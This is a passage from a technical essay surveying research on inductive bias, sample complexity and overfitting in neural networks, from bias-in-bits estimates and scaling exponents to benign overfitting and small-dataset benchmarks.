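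They tried two sets of functions. The first contains random smooth functions, defined by a kernel and conditioned to pass through the training examples. The second contains fully connected neural networks trained from different random starting weights. Hardly any sampled function reaches the target error, so they could not count successes. Instead they measured the test error of each sample, fitted a three-parameter curve (a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution) to these errors, and used the curve to calculate how rare a success would be. This choice of curve has a theoretical basis for the random smooth functions, because their squared error follows a distribution of this general family.

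| Task | Bits needed, kernel functions | Bits needed, trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (balancing a pole) | 29 | 1 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327 |
| One-shot Omniglot, five characters | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The order of the tasks agrees with the earlier paper, but the amounts of bias are now small enough that a person could imagine supplying them. The gap between the columns is the bias gained by choosing neural networks over kernel functions, which is about 2,500 bits on MNIST but only about 900 on Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues explain the Omniglot result by saying that a plain network, unlike specialized few-shot methods, has no built-in expectation that the new image relates to its label as the example images relate to theirs.

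The precision claimed in the title is harder to accept, because almost all of each large estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond any data. For the network column, the researchers trained 100 networks per task, which can directly show what one network in a hundred does, or fewer than 7 bits. The 327 bits for CIFAR-10 correspond to one network in about 10⁹⁸. For the kernel column, they drew 100,000 samples, enough to measure about 17 bits directly, but the estimates for the image tasks were near 2,600 bits. The paper's error guarantee assumes that the curve is accurate that far from the data. The paper also gives the sampling error as proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled hypotheses, but averages of random samples converge only at the rate 1/√n.

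The comparison of individual models is less convincing. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network, on MNIST both receive 0 bits, which means that a typical fully connected network from the sample did better. This implausible result probably comes from a conversion. The curve requires squared errors, but earlier publications reported accuracies, so the researchers set the squared error to one minus the accuracy. This can make a good model look worse than one that has learned nothing. A network that gives each of ten classes a score of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.09, averaged over the ten outputs, while a model with 90% accuracy is assigned 0.10. On SVHN, where the better models have very low error rates, the estimates do separate the models, from 0 bits for a fully connected network to 507 for DenseNet, a convolutional one.

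The follow-up corrects the prior and replaces the loose bound with an estimate, but it still calculates a model's bias from the model's test error, which is circular.

### Attempts since 2025

Researchers have since mostly given up on finding a single number for each task. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, came closest to measuring the probability in the original definition. They studied small networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and asked how test accuracy is distributed among the networks that fit the training data perfectly. Random guessing would almost never find such a network, so they used a random walk through the possible weights, a method from statistical physics. The walk steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often, and so reaches the rare ones. The longest run took 645 hours.

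They then compared the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit the training data with the accuracy that gradient descent achieves. On MNIST with 30 examples, these accuracies were 28.5% and 58.7% for the smallest design. With 600 examples, they were 75.0% and 88.5%. For all three designs, the gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30, both on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, though for one design it widened between 300 and 600.

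Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much the optimizer contributes, and Pakman and colleagues trace the conflict to sample size. The experiments in which networks drawn at random from those that fit the data performed poorly had used at most 32 examples. With few examples, the architecture alone does not provide enough bias for the typical fitting network to perform well, and the optimizer has to supply much of the rest. This is some of the most direct evidence that a learner needs more bias when it has fewer examples, although it comes from tiny networks with unusual weights and at most 600 examples. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives theoretical guarantees from the architecture alone for networks drawn uniformly from those that fit the data.

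Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the uniform prior with the network's own. They defined the reduced entropy by taking −log of the probability that a network with random weights computes the target to within a given error, then dividing by the number of neurons per layer, in the limit of very wide layers. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth, three conditions are equivalent: the reduced entropy grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs, a network of polynomial width can compute the target, and the learner needs only polynomially many examples.

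This fixes the flaw that the all-zero and random versions of ImageNet exposed. A parity of a few inputs has a small circuit and therefore a low reduced entropy, and a random function on many inputs has neither. But the theorem assumes an idealized Bayesian learner that reweights all possible networks by how well they fit the data. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that ordinary training finds the same solutions or that the constants are practical.

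Measuring bias in bits does not show which functions the bias favours, however good the prior. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) proposes a separate term for the mismatch between a learner's bias and the task, but its relation to the earlier measures is still unclear. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the form of the bias. When the loss still has a slope at the end of training, the researchers assume that a hidden penalty is balancing it, and they search for the penalty whose slope cancels it. The method recovered penalties the researchers had deliberately added and reproduced the known effect of stopping training early in linear regression. It did less well on dropout, which switches off random units during training. A simple penalty on large weights explained only a small part of what dropout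 does, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

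## What makes a problem hard to learn from few examples?

Problems are hard to learn for different reasons, which a single measure of difficulty in bits does not distinguish. The inputs may vary in many independent ways. The target function may have a structure that the learner does not use. It may also be a kind of function that the learner learns late, or one that takes too much computation to find. A stronger inductive bias is the right remedy for only some of these difficulties.

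### Inputs with many dimensions

Suppose a learner assumes only that the target function is smooth, so that similar inputs have similar outputs. Its prediction for a new input is then roughly the output of the nearest training example, and the error grows with the distance between the two inputs. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to bound the error of any smooth function that fits its training examples exactly. When the inputs fill a space of intrinsic dimension d, the distance from a new input to the nearest of n examples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). The bound shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples.

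| Intrinsic dimension | Data-scaling exponent (1/d) | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 0.05 | about 1 million times |
| 40 | 0.025 | about 1 trillion times |

Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Assuming more smoothness softens it. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, starts from the classical result for noisy labels. If the target has, roughly speaking, p derivatives, the best squared error that any method can guarantee falls as

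n^(−2p/(2p + d))

With 20 dimensions and smoothness p = 1, halving the typical error (quartering the squared error) takes about 4 million times as much data. With p = 10, it takes 16 times as much. To keep the same rate, p has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. Smoothness is an inductive bias, so for this kind of difficulty, more dimensions do require a stronger assumption at a fixed sample size.

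The number of dimensions in real data is harder to establish. One common method divides each data point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In two dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, it does so for about one point in a thousand, so the distribution of the ratios gives an estimate of d.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used such estimates to test whether d determines how fast neural networks improve. Their theory predicts how error falls as the network grows, assuming unlimited data. A network with W weights can divide the inputs into roughly W regions and fit a straight piece in each. Each region is about W^(−1/d) wide, and a straight piece misses a smooth function by about the square of that width, so the squared error falls as W^(−4/d). They trained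 "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features and found that the exponent was close to 4/d. The formula also fitted a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10 well, but the trends on three other image datasets were less clear.

Bahri and colleagues found the same 4/d exponent when they varied the number of training examples in teacher–student experiments, but they describe the relationship as "less clear" on standard image datasets. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed performance but not the exponent. A task can therefore become easier without performance improving any faster as examples are added.

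Language is a harder test of the theory. Sharma and Kaplan took a published exponent of 0.076 for GPT-type models, which implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in the activations of GPT-2. This is consistent with their theory, which treats 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but the prediction is far from precise. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, later tested data scaling directly. They trained models with 125 million weights on web text, database code and simple synthetic stories, varying the amount of text across three orders of magnitude. The exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, and the formula 2/(2 + d) predicted each of them to within 0.02. If a power law with these exponents held throughout, halving the loss would take 100 to 1,000 times as much text.

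That agreement is weaker than it looks. The three exponents differ by at most 0.05, so an error of 0.02 is large by comparison. The formula also assumes p = 1, and with p = 2 the same dimension would give an exponent of about 0.2. Havrilla and Liao put the dimension of web text at roughly 15, a sixth of the earlier figure, and the difference may come partly from how the two teams sampled their activations. Sharma and Kaplan got about 7 when they used words from a single passage instead of from thousands of passages, so text may not have one intrinsic dimension.

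Three papers from 2026 give reasons to be more cautious about inferring intrinsic dimension from scaling curves. An exponent of 0.1 implies 10 dimensions if the law is 1/d, 18 if it is 2/(2 + d), 20 if it is 2/d and 40 if it is 4/d. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d to convert published curves into dimensions, but only as order-of-magnitude estimates, because a measured exponent also depends on how well training worked and how well the data covered the inputs. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, where the intrinsic dimension is undefined. The standard estimators still return a plausible number, and the fitted exponent changes by a factor of 1.5 as the problem size changes, which the theory gives no reason to expect. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives an exponent for network size that falls with intrinsic dimension but rises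 with the smoothness of the target and the reuse of weights. The theory reliably predicts that a higher intrinsic dimension makes a problem need more data, but not how much data a particular real task needs.

### Structure that a learner can use

The curse of dimensionality applies when the target may depend on all its inputs at once in an arbitrary smooth way. Many functions have more structure. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the example of a function that combines eight inputs in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, and finally the last two results, so each of its seven parts has only two inputs.

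A network with one hidden layer cannot make use of this arrangement. To guarantee an error of at most ε for functions of eight inputs with p derivatives, it needs on the order of ε^(−8/p) units. A deep network with the same layout as the function needs about 7 × ε^(−2/p). For ε = 0.1 and p = 1, that is 100 million units compared with 700, ignoring constant factors. Poggio and colleagues attribute the reduction to locality, meaning that each part receives only a few inputs, rather than to weight sharing between parts, which people often regard as the main feature of convolutional networks.

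These figures are for the size of the network. Schmidt-Hieber proved a corresponding result for the number of examples. When the target is a composition of functions, the error falls at the rate of its hardest part, and the total number of inputs drops out of the exponent. Take 20 inputs combined in pairs, with every part twice differentiable:

- Without the composition, the squared error falls as n^(−1/6), and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as much data.
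- With the composition, it falls as n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and the same improvement takes about 32 times as much data.

The network can learn from the data which inputs belong together. The theorem allows it to have far more weights than examples, provided that only a limited number of the weights are nonzero, and fitting the data determines which ones. The structure helps only a learner that can use it. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that a standard statistical method, which builds functions out of small localized waves, learns the same targets at a slower rate. The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes training finds a sparse network close to the best possible one, which gradient descent may not do.

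Sharma and Kaplan found that networks can learn such a split without being given it. They added the outputs of two teacher networks, one with three inputs and one with six, and trained student networks on the sum. The measured dimension of the data was about nine, but the students improved as they would have on the six-dimensional part alone. This experiment also used unlimited data.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time (one that grows polynomially with the size of the input) has this kind of structure, meaning it is a composition of a manageable number of parts with few inputs each. Deep networks can therefore represent all such functions efficiently. However, computer scientists showed in 1986 that, under a standard assumption of cryptography,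 no efficient method can learn every such function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

Danhofer and colleagues' theorem thus makes compositionality a weak assumption, since almost every function anyone would try to learn is compositional. A learner also needs a hint about which composition the target has. This hint can come from the architecture, from further properties of the parts, or from data about the intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues argue that every efficiently computable function becomes learnable given training examples for each part, and they see step-by-step text as one source of such examples for language models.

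Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tested architectures that build in a hint about the problem's structure. The target function was a sum of sine waves, each varying along one direction in the input space. In a simplified model of learning, an ordinary network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while a modular network, which gives each module its own low-dimensional view of the input, needs a number that does not depend on the input dimension.

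In the experiments, an ordinary network beat a modular one on the sine waves. The modular network had the right form, but gradient descent did not point its modules in the right directions. Boopathy and colleagues added a step before training. They reasoned that wrong directions make the data harder to fit, so they calculated how large the weights must be to fit the training data exactly for a given set of directions. They then adjusted the directions to make those weights smaller. Modular networks that started from these directions needed fewer examples than either of the others. The number of examples needed still grew with the dimension, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training. On a variant with five modules and curved instead of straight projections, the test loss was 1.30 for the ordinary network, 0.56 for the plain modular one and 0.39 for the modular one with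 the extra step.

When a task has structure, the useful inductive bias matches that structure, but a matching architecture alone does not always provide it.

### A target that does not suit the learner

For a given learner, some functions are much easier to learn than others, even when they depend on the same few inputs. The clearest theory of this concerns kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, as scored by a function called the kernel. The theory matters for neural networks because very wide ones, under certain conditions, behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel.

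Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out how the average error of this method falls with sample size. For a given kernel and a given source of inputs, one can split any target into component functions. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, a number that measures how much weight the kernel gives it. After n examples, the average prediction contains each component at a fraction

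λ / (λ + κ/n)

of its true strength, where κ is the same for all components and depends on the whole set of eigenvalues and on the regularization. When κ/n is 0.01, a component with λ = 1 is present at 99% of its strength, one with λ = 0.01 at 50%, and one with λ = 0.0001 at 1%. More examples lower κ/n, and the learner picks up the next components.

Canatar and colleagues call this fixed order of learning spectral bias. Task-model alignment is how much of a target's strength lies in components with large eigenvalues. Canatar et al. proved that if, for every k, the top k components hold a larger share of one target's strength than of another's, the first target has lower normalized error at every sample size.

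In their plain-language article *How Neural Networks Escape Perils of Overparameterization*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan compare two tasks on handwritten digits. A very wide network needs fewer examples to separate 0s from 1s than to separate 8s from 9s. The two components of its kernel with the largest eigenvalues separate the 0s from the 1s but leave the 8s and 9s mixed together. A kernel that ranked its components differently could make the 8s and 9s the easier pair to separate. Difficulty in this sense therefore depends on both the task and the learner.

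In *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, Bordelon and Pehlevan apply the same analysis to recordings from the visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns. A simple readout fitted to the recorded activity needed fewer examples to learn rules that treat a broad range of stripe orientations alike than rules that change quickly with orientation. Because the learner was this readout, the result does not show how fast the mice themselves would learn.

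When a problem is hard because the kernel is poorly aligned with the target, the learner needs a different bias, not just a stronger one. Concentrating the kernel's weight on fewer components strengthens the bias, which helps if the target lies among those components and hurts if it does not.

Neural networks usually prefer simple functions, and Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where this preference is wrong. They varied the activation function, the curve that every unit of a network applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it seems to be a main source of the preference for simplicity. They replaced it with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a new network with the current curve, then adjusted the curve to improve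 performance on held-out examples.

On four image classification datasets, learned activation functions brought almost no gain, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many networks already use. When the network had to output a single number for the same images, such as the value of the digit, instead of choosing among ten classes, accuracy fell. The learned activation functions now gave a clear improvement, and the better networks computed more complex functions. Changing only the form of the output was enough to make the usual preference for simple functions unhelpful.

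Teney and colleagues found similar gains on tables of data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned curves closed the gap. Simple functions worked better on some datasets and complex ones on others. These experiments used small fully connected networks, and the researchers point out that complexity is only one dimension of bias. On the house-number photographs, networks with different curves reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. Still, the evidence is enough to reject the idea that harder tasks always benefit from a stronger preference for simplicity.

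### Rules that are cheap to identify and expensive to find

As the counting argument for parities showed, 22 examples are enough to identify a parity of 3 inputs out of 100, if the learner can check every candidate. In general, the number of examples needed grows only as k × log D, where k is the number of relevant inputs and D is the total number of inputs. The difficulty is in the computation, because researchers widely believe that no method is much faster than trying every combination of k inputs when some labels are wrong.

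Gradient descent has particular trouble with parities because a learner that knows only some of the relevant inputs, such as two out of three, can predict the label no better than chance. A small adjustment toward the right inputs therefore barely reduces the error, and the gradient contains almost no information about which direction to move.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turned this into a lower bound on four resources together. Multiply the number of examples, the number of weights and the number of training steps, then divide by the probability of success that one is willing to accept. If the result is less than about half the number of candidate parities, there is some parity that training fails to learn. For 10 relevant inputs out of 100, half the number of candidates is about 8.7 × 10¹². A network with a million weights that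 trains for 10,000 steps and has to succeed nearly every time then needs roughly 870 examples or more, ignoring logarithmic factors, where an exhaustive search needs 49. (The bound allows for worst-case errors in the gradients. For 3 inputs out of 100 it is too weak to matter.)

Edelman and colleagues proved that a wider network can make up for a shortage of examples. Suppose that 4 of 100 inputs matter and that each unit starts out connected to 20 inputs chosen at random. About one unit in 800 is connected to all four relevant inputs. Such a unit has to distinguish them from only 16 others, so the number of examples it needs scales roughly with 20³ = 8,000, compared with 100³ = 1 million for a unit connected to every input. A wider network has more units, so it is more likely to contain one connected to all four.

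They then trained about 200,000 networks with two layers, with widths from 10 to 100,000 units and datasets from 100 to 1 million examples. Extra width raised the chance of success, shortened training and let networks learn parities perfectly from datasets that were too small for narrower ones. Starting each unit with only two connections brought further gains of all three kinds. With barely enough data, networks needed many more training steps, and some fitted their training examples long before they did well on new ones. For some narrower networks, adding examples made success less likely over some range of dataset sizes.

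All this depends on the network changing its internal features during training. With any fixed kernel, the number of examples needed to learn a parity of k out of D inputs grows as Dᵏ, however wide the network. For 3 inputs out of 100, that is on the order of a million examples. A learner whose preferences cannot adapt to the data needs more examples when those preferences don't match the problem.

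Parities are an artificial extreme, so Edelman and colleagues tried the same changes on 16 real tabular datasets, some of them cut down to small samples. Wider networks almost always generalized better, and sparse starting connections sometimes helped, especially on the smallest samples. In some cases the networks beat carefully tuned random forests, which average many decision trees. The researchers call these comparisons preliminary.

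### Why a smaller hypothesis space is not enough

In these experiments, wider networks needed fewer examples, contrary to Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, even though extra width enlarges the set of functions a network can represent. When the target is hard, a small network may not be able to represent any function close to it.

In experiments by Bahri and colleagues, when a network was small and data were plentiful, the gap between its loss and its final value shrank in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data halved the gap. This held for every architecture and dataset they tried, whatever the dimension. But the final value is the lowest loss a network of that size can reach, and for a generic smooth target it falls only slowly as the network grows. At 20 dimensions, the 4/d law implies that halving that loss takes 32 times as many weights, and the larger network then needs more data before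 the 1/n rate applies again.

The sparse networks in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem avoid this choice between a small network and a large sample. Their space contains complicated functions, but the limit on nonzero weights keeps the fitted function no more complicated than the data can support. For parities, sparse starting connections similarly favor rules that involve few inputs without excluding others, because every connection can still change during training. The "stronger bias" that a hard problem needs when examples are few therefore has to mean a stronger preference for the right functions within a space large enough to contain them.

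## Do large neural networks overfit small datasets?

Textbooks long taught that a large hypothesis space risks overfitting when examples are few. On this view, error on new examples follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It first falls, because the model can fit more of the real pattern, and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance features of the training sample. A model with more parameters than examples can usually fit its training set perfectly, so this view predicts that it will have high error on new examples. Wilson cites a standard statistics textbook that tells readers to expect poor generalization from a model with zero training error.

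Parameter count was always a poor measure of the risk of overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. With a large enough α, the curve can fit any pattern of labels on suitably chosen inputs. Neural networks were later an example of the opposite, with millions of parameters and little overfitting.

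### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Zhang and co-authors replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their error on new images was necessarily high because the labels were unrelated to the images. The same networks, trained on the true labels, also fitted almost perfectly and did well on new images.

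Zhang and co-authors found that networks can fit arbitrary random labels almost perfectly, so the set of functions that training can reach is not small. Classical theory therefore cannot explain the networks' good results by a small effective hypothesis space. Accuracy on real images also fell only slightly when they switched off data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, so these regularizers could not be the main explanation either.

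Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why no classical guarantee can cover a network that fits every training label when labels are noisy. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, the best possible rule has an error of 10%, while the network has a training error of zero. The gap between the network's training error and its true error is therefore at least 10 points, however many examples it has seen. The network can still do well without contradicting the theory, which requires a simple hypothesis space only for a guarantee.

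Few researchers would now consider the result a mystery peculiar to neural networks. Wilson reproduces it on CIFAR-10 images with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression. The Gaussian process fits all the training labels, and its accuracy on new images declines steadily as the share of altered labels grows.

### Double descent

In 2019, Belkin and co-authors measured test error in models on both sides of the interpolation threshold, the model size at which a perfect fit to the training data first becomes possible. Test error rose as models approached the threshold, consistent with the textbook account, but fell again beyond it, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They found this second descent in neural networks and in ensembles of decision trees. Physicists had described it in simple learning models as early as 1989.

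A linear model shows where the peak comes from. In one of Wilson's demonstrations, every input feature equals the correct label plus random noise. For instance, the training set might be a single example with label 1, and the noise might have a typical size of 1.

- With one feature, only one weight fits the example exactly. If the noise happens to be −0.9, the feature is 0.1 and the weight must be 10. The model then multiplies the noise in every later example by ten.
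- With 100 features, endlessly many sets of weights fit exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the work over all the features. The prediction for a new example comes to about half its label, with a random error of about 0.07.

The larger model's predictions are half as large as they should be, but it no longer amplifies noise. A model just large enough to fit the training data does worst. In the linear model, this threshold is where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, so a smaller sample puts a large model further past it.

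The peak is also easy to miss in practice. The image experiments in *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) showed no clear spike in error at the threshold, and a visible trace of the peak appeared mainly in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Sterkenburg and colleagues also report a 2023 criticism that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second descent disappears and the error curve becomes an ordinary U when one counts effective instead of nominal parameters.

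### Fitting noise without much harm

In 2020, Bartlett and co-authors coined the term "benign overfitting" for a perfect fit to noisy data that does little damage to predictions. Some researchers prefer "benign interpolation", since overfitting normally implies damage. In the linear models where the mathematics is clearest, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which does the predicting, and a spiky part, which makes the function pass through each noisy example but barely changes it between examples.

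In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk placed 400 training points on a square grid. Every point inside a small circle had the label 1, and each point outside had a 15% chance of that label. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units until it fitted every point, including the noisy ones. It classified 85% of new points correctly. By the dimensions they give, no classifier could exceed about 86%, although they put the ceiling nearer 90%. The network's mistakes formed small patches around the noisy points.

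They then split the network's last layer into eight sub-networks, each of which still fitted all 400 points. Each was right on 79% to 82% of new points. Much of the network's extra size had gone into averaging, which cancelled some of the errors because the sub-networks' mistakes only partly coincided. A random forest gains from averaging trees in a similar way.

### Soft bias in a polynomial

Wilson argues that all three findings occur because a very flexible hypothesis space does no harm if training favours simple functions among those that fit. To show this, he compared three polynomials, and the penalized one matched or beat the other two at every sample size. The target functions were a polynomial of degree 2, a polynomial of degree 15, and the wave cos(1.5πx). He drew between 10 and 100 training inputs, measured the error on 100 new ones, and repeated this 100 times for each sample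 size.

The penalized model minimizes its squared error plus

0.0001 × (1²w₁² + 2²w₂² + … + 15²w₁₅²)

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. A given coefficient on x¹⁵ costs 225 times as much as the same coefficient on x, and all the costs are small. With 10 examples, a polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients and can fit the data in endlessly many ways. The unpenalized version has nothing to steer it toward a sensible one, whereas the penalty selects a fit that relies on low powers. With 100 examples, the data can pay for high powers where the target needs them.

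A degree-150 polynomial with a steeper penalty, one that doubles with each extra power, reproduces the random-label result. It fits structured data sensibly and also passes through every point when the data are pure noise.

Ordinary neural networks have no such penalty written into them, but Wilson argues that size itself supplies one. As a network grows, "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely raise the training error, take up an ever larger share of the weight settings that fit, so training is more likely to end in one. Flat solutions need less precise weights and so compress into fewer bits, which makes the countable-hypothesis bound tighter. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) found a matching pattern in small experiments on standard image sets. Training on small batches of examples led to much flatter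 solutions than training on large batches, and to a test error 1.61 points lower.

Evidence from small datasets conflicts with this account. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares the solutions networks reach when trained on a small sample with those they reach on a larger one, measuring the flatness and volume of both by the training error on the small sample. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solutions from the small sample were flatter and occupied far more volume, yet generalized much worse. Better solutions existed, but they occupied too little volume for training on few examples to find them. This agrees with the earlier finding by Pakman and colleagues that typical networks fitting 30 digits perfectly are poor classifiers. Larger networks favour solutions that occupy more volume, and with few examples those solutions often generalize poorly.

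### Whether simplicity explains anything

Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint about the missing theorem is a more basic objection to this explanation. Classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions, which can have low capacity even if every function in it is complicated. Wilson and others appeal instead to the simplicity of the one function that training selects.

A function's simplicity also depends on how it is written. In powers of x, a straight line takes one term and the wave cos(1.5πx) takes many, while the reverse is true in a sum of waves. Wilson's penalty therefore includes a choice of how to write functions, which is part of the inductive bias.

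Wilson can reply that the countable-hypothesis bound does apply to individual functions and gives useful guarantees for real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data also compress well under the chosen prior. That these functions compress well is a fact about the data that still needs explaining. They discuss three possible explanations. The world may be simple in general, which they find too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or the preference for simplicity may suit only certain domains, as the experiments by Teney and colleagues on tabular data suggest.

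Wilson shows that a flexible model need not overfit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues show that nothing guarantees it won't. The lack of a guarantee matters most for small samples, where the model's inductive bias determines most of the answer and there are few examples to correct it. We therefore need experiments to find out how well large networks do on small datasets.

### Tables with a few hundred rows

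Olson and colleagues collected 116 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), covering fields from agriculture to credit scoring. The median dataset had 601 examples and the smallest had 10. They trained the same ten-layer network on each without tuning its settings. The network averaged 155 parameters per training example, far more than the classical rules allow.

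A random forest of 500 trees, the best method in an earlier comparison on these datasets, did better than the network on 72 of the 116. Its average lead was 2.4 percentage points, which shrank to 1.5 when the researchers added dropout to the network. A network that badly overfitted would have lost by much more. On the monks-2 dataset, the network was right 90.3% of the time and the forest 62.9%, which is worse than always guessing the more common answer (65.0%).

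*Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compares infinitely wide networks with other methods on 90 UCI datasets. Such networks behave like kernel methods, which makes it possible to compute their predictions exactly.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | 81.95% |
| Random forest | 81.56% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% |
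| Finite network (better of two sets of starting weights) | 81.02% |
| Polynomial kernel | 78.21% |

I would not read much into the first two rows, since the infinite network won on 42 datasets and the forest on 40.

The comparison between the finite and infinite networks is more informative about overfitting. Making the network infinitely wide raised accuracy by about a percentage point. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because infinite width removes the randomness of the starting weights, and that randomness makes finite networks less stable on small samples.

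*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), by contrast, describes neural networks as consistently worse than random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on UCI datasets of under 1,000 examples. That ranking is mostly right for ordinary finite networks, but the gap was narrow in experiments by Olson and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues. Excess size is an unlikely cause of the gap, because an infinitely wide network did best. Teney and colleagues closed a similar gap on tabular data by changing the activation function, which suggests that the network's inductive bias was poorly matched to such data.

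### Photographs with a few examples per class

Bornschein and colleagues trained image networks of different sizes on standard datasets and on subsets of them, down to a few images per class. For each combination of network and dataset size, they chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) on held-out data. With about 2.3 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-101 with 16 times the usual number of parameters did no worse than the standard one. The width needed for near-optimal results was about the same with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million. They concluded that shrinking a network to suit a small dataset is neither necessary nor desirable.

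The networks' confidence did overfit. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which for each image is −ln of the probability the network gives to the right class. This is 2.3 if the probability is 0.1 and 9.2 if it is 0.0001, although the network may misclassify the image in both cases. As training went on, cross-entropy on new images rose steeply while the error rate stayed flat. Dividing all of a network's output scores by one number, fitted on held-out images, removed the problem without changing any answer. A study that reports only cross-entropy can therefore show severe overfitting in a network that classifies new images as accurately as before.

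Arora and colleagues tested infinitely wide convolutional networks on small random samples of CIFAR-10, against an ordinary ResNet-34.

| Training images | ResNet-34 | Infinitely wide network, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59% | 15.33% |
| 80 | 23.32% | 25.48% |
| 320 | 33.15% | 36.57% |
| 640 | 41.66% | 42.63% |
| 1,280 | 49.14% | 48.86% |

The infinitely wide network performed slightly better with up to 640 images, but its advantage was gone by 1,280. The two networks differ in architecture and training as well as width, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no sign that unlimited width is harmful when images are scarce.

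Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that low-complexity networks can do better when there are few examples. Without data augmentation, three plain convolutional networks beat the more elaborate ResNet-20 by roughly 10 points on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 320 images per class. ResNet-20 came out ahead only at 1,280 images per class.

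Their figures show that the number of parameters was not the reason. The plain networks had about 27,000, 102,000 and 398,000 parameters and scored much alike. ResNet-20 has 273,000, fewer than the largest plain network, which beat it. It counts as the most complex of the four because it performs the most arithmetic, but it also has a different layout, and the researchers trained it with a different optimizer. They recorded the best test accuracy each run reached at any time, which would hide any overfitting late in training. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of architecture matters on small samples, but weak evidence that size does.

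### Parameters per image

Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, make the strongest recent case against large models. They trained five versions of YOLO11, a widely used object detector, with 2.6 million to 57 million parameters, to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs of Madagascar. They planned 180 runs, training each version on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data at three image resolutions and with three random seeds. They measured performance with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more panels with fewer false alarms. The score fell as the number of parameters per training image rose from about 300 to 80,000. They took this as confirmation that excess capacity harms generalization.

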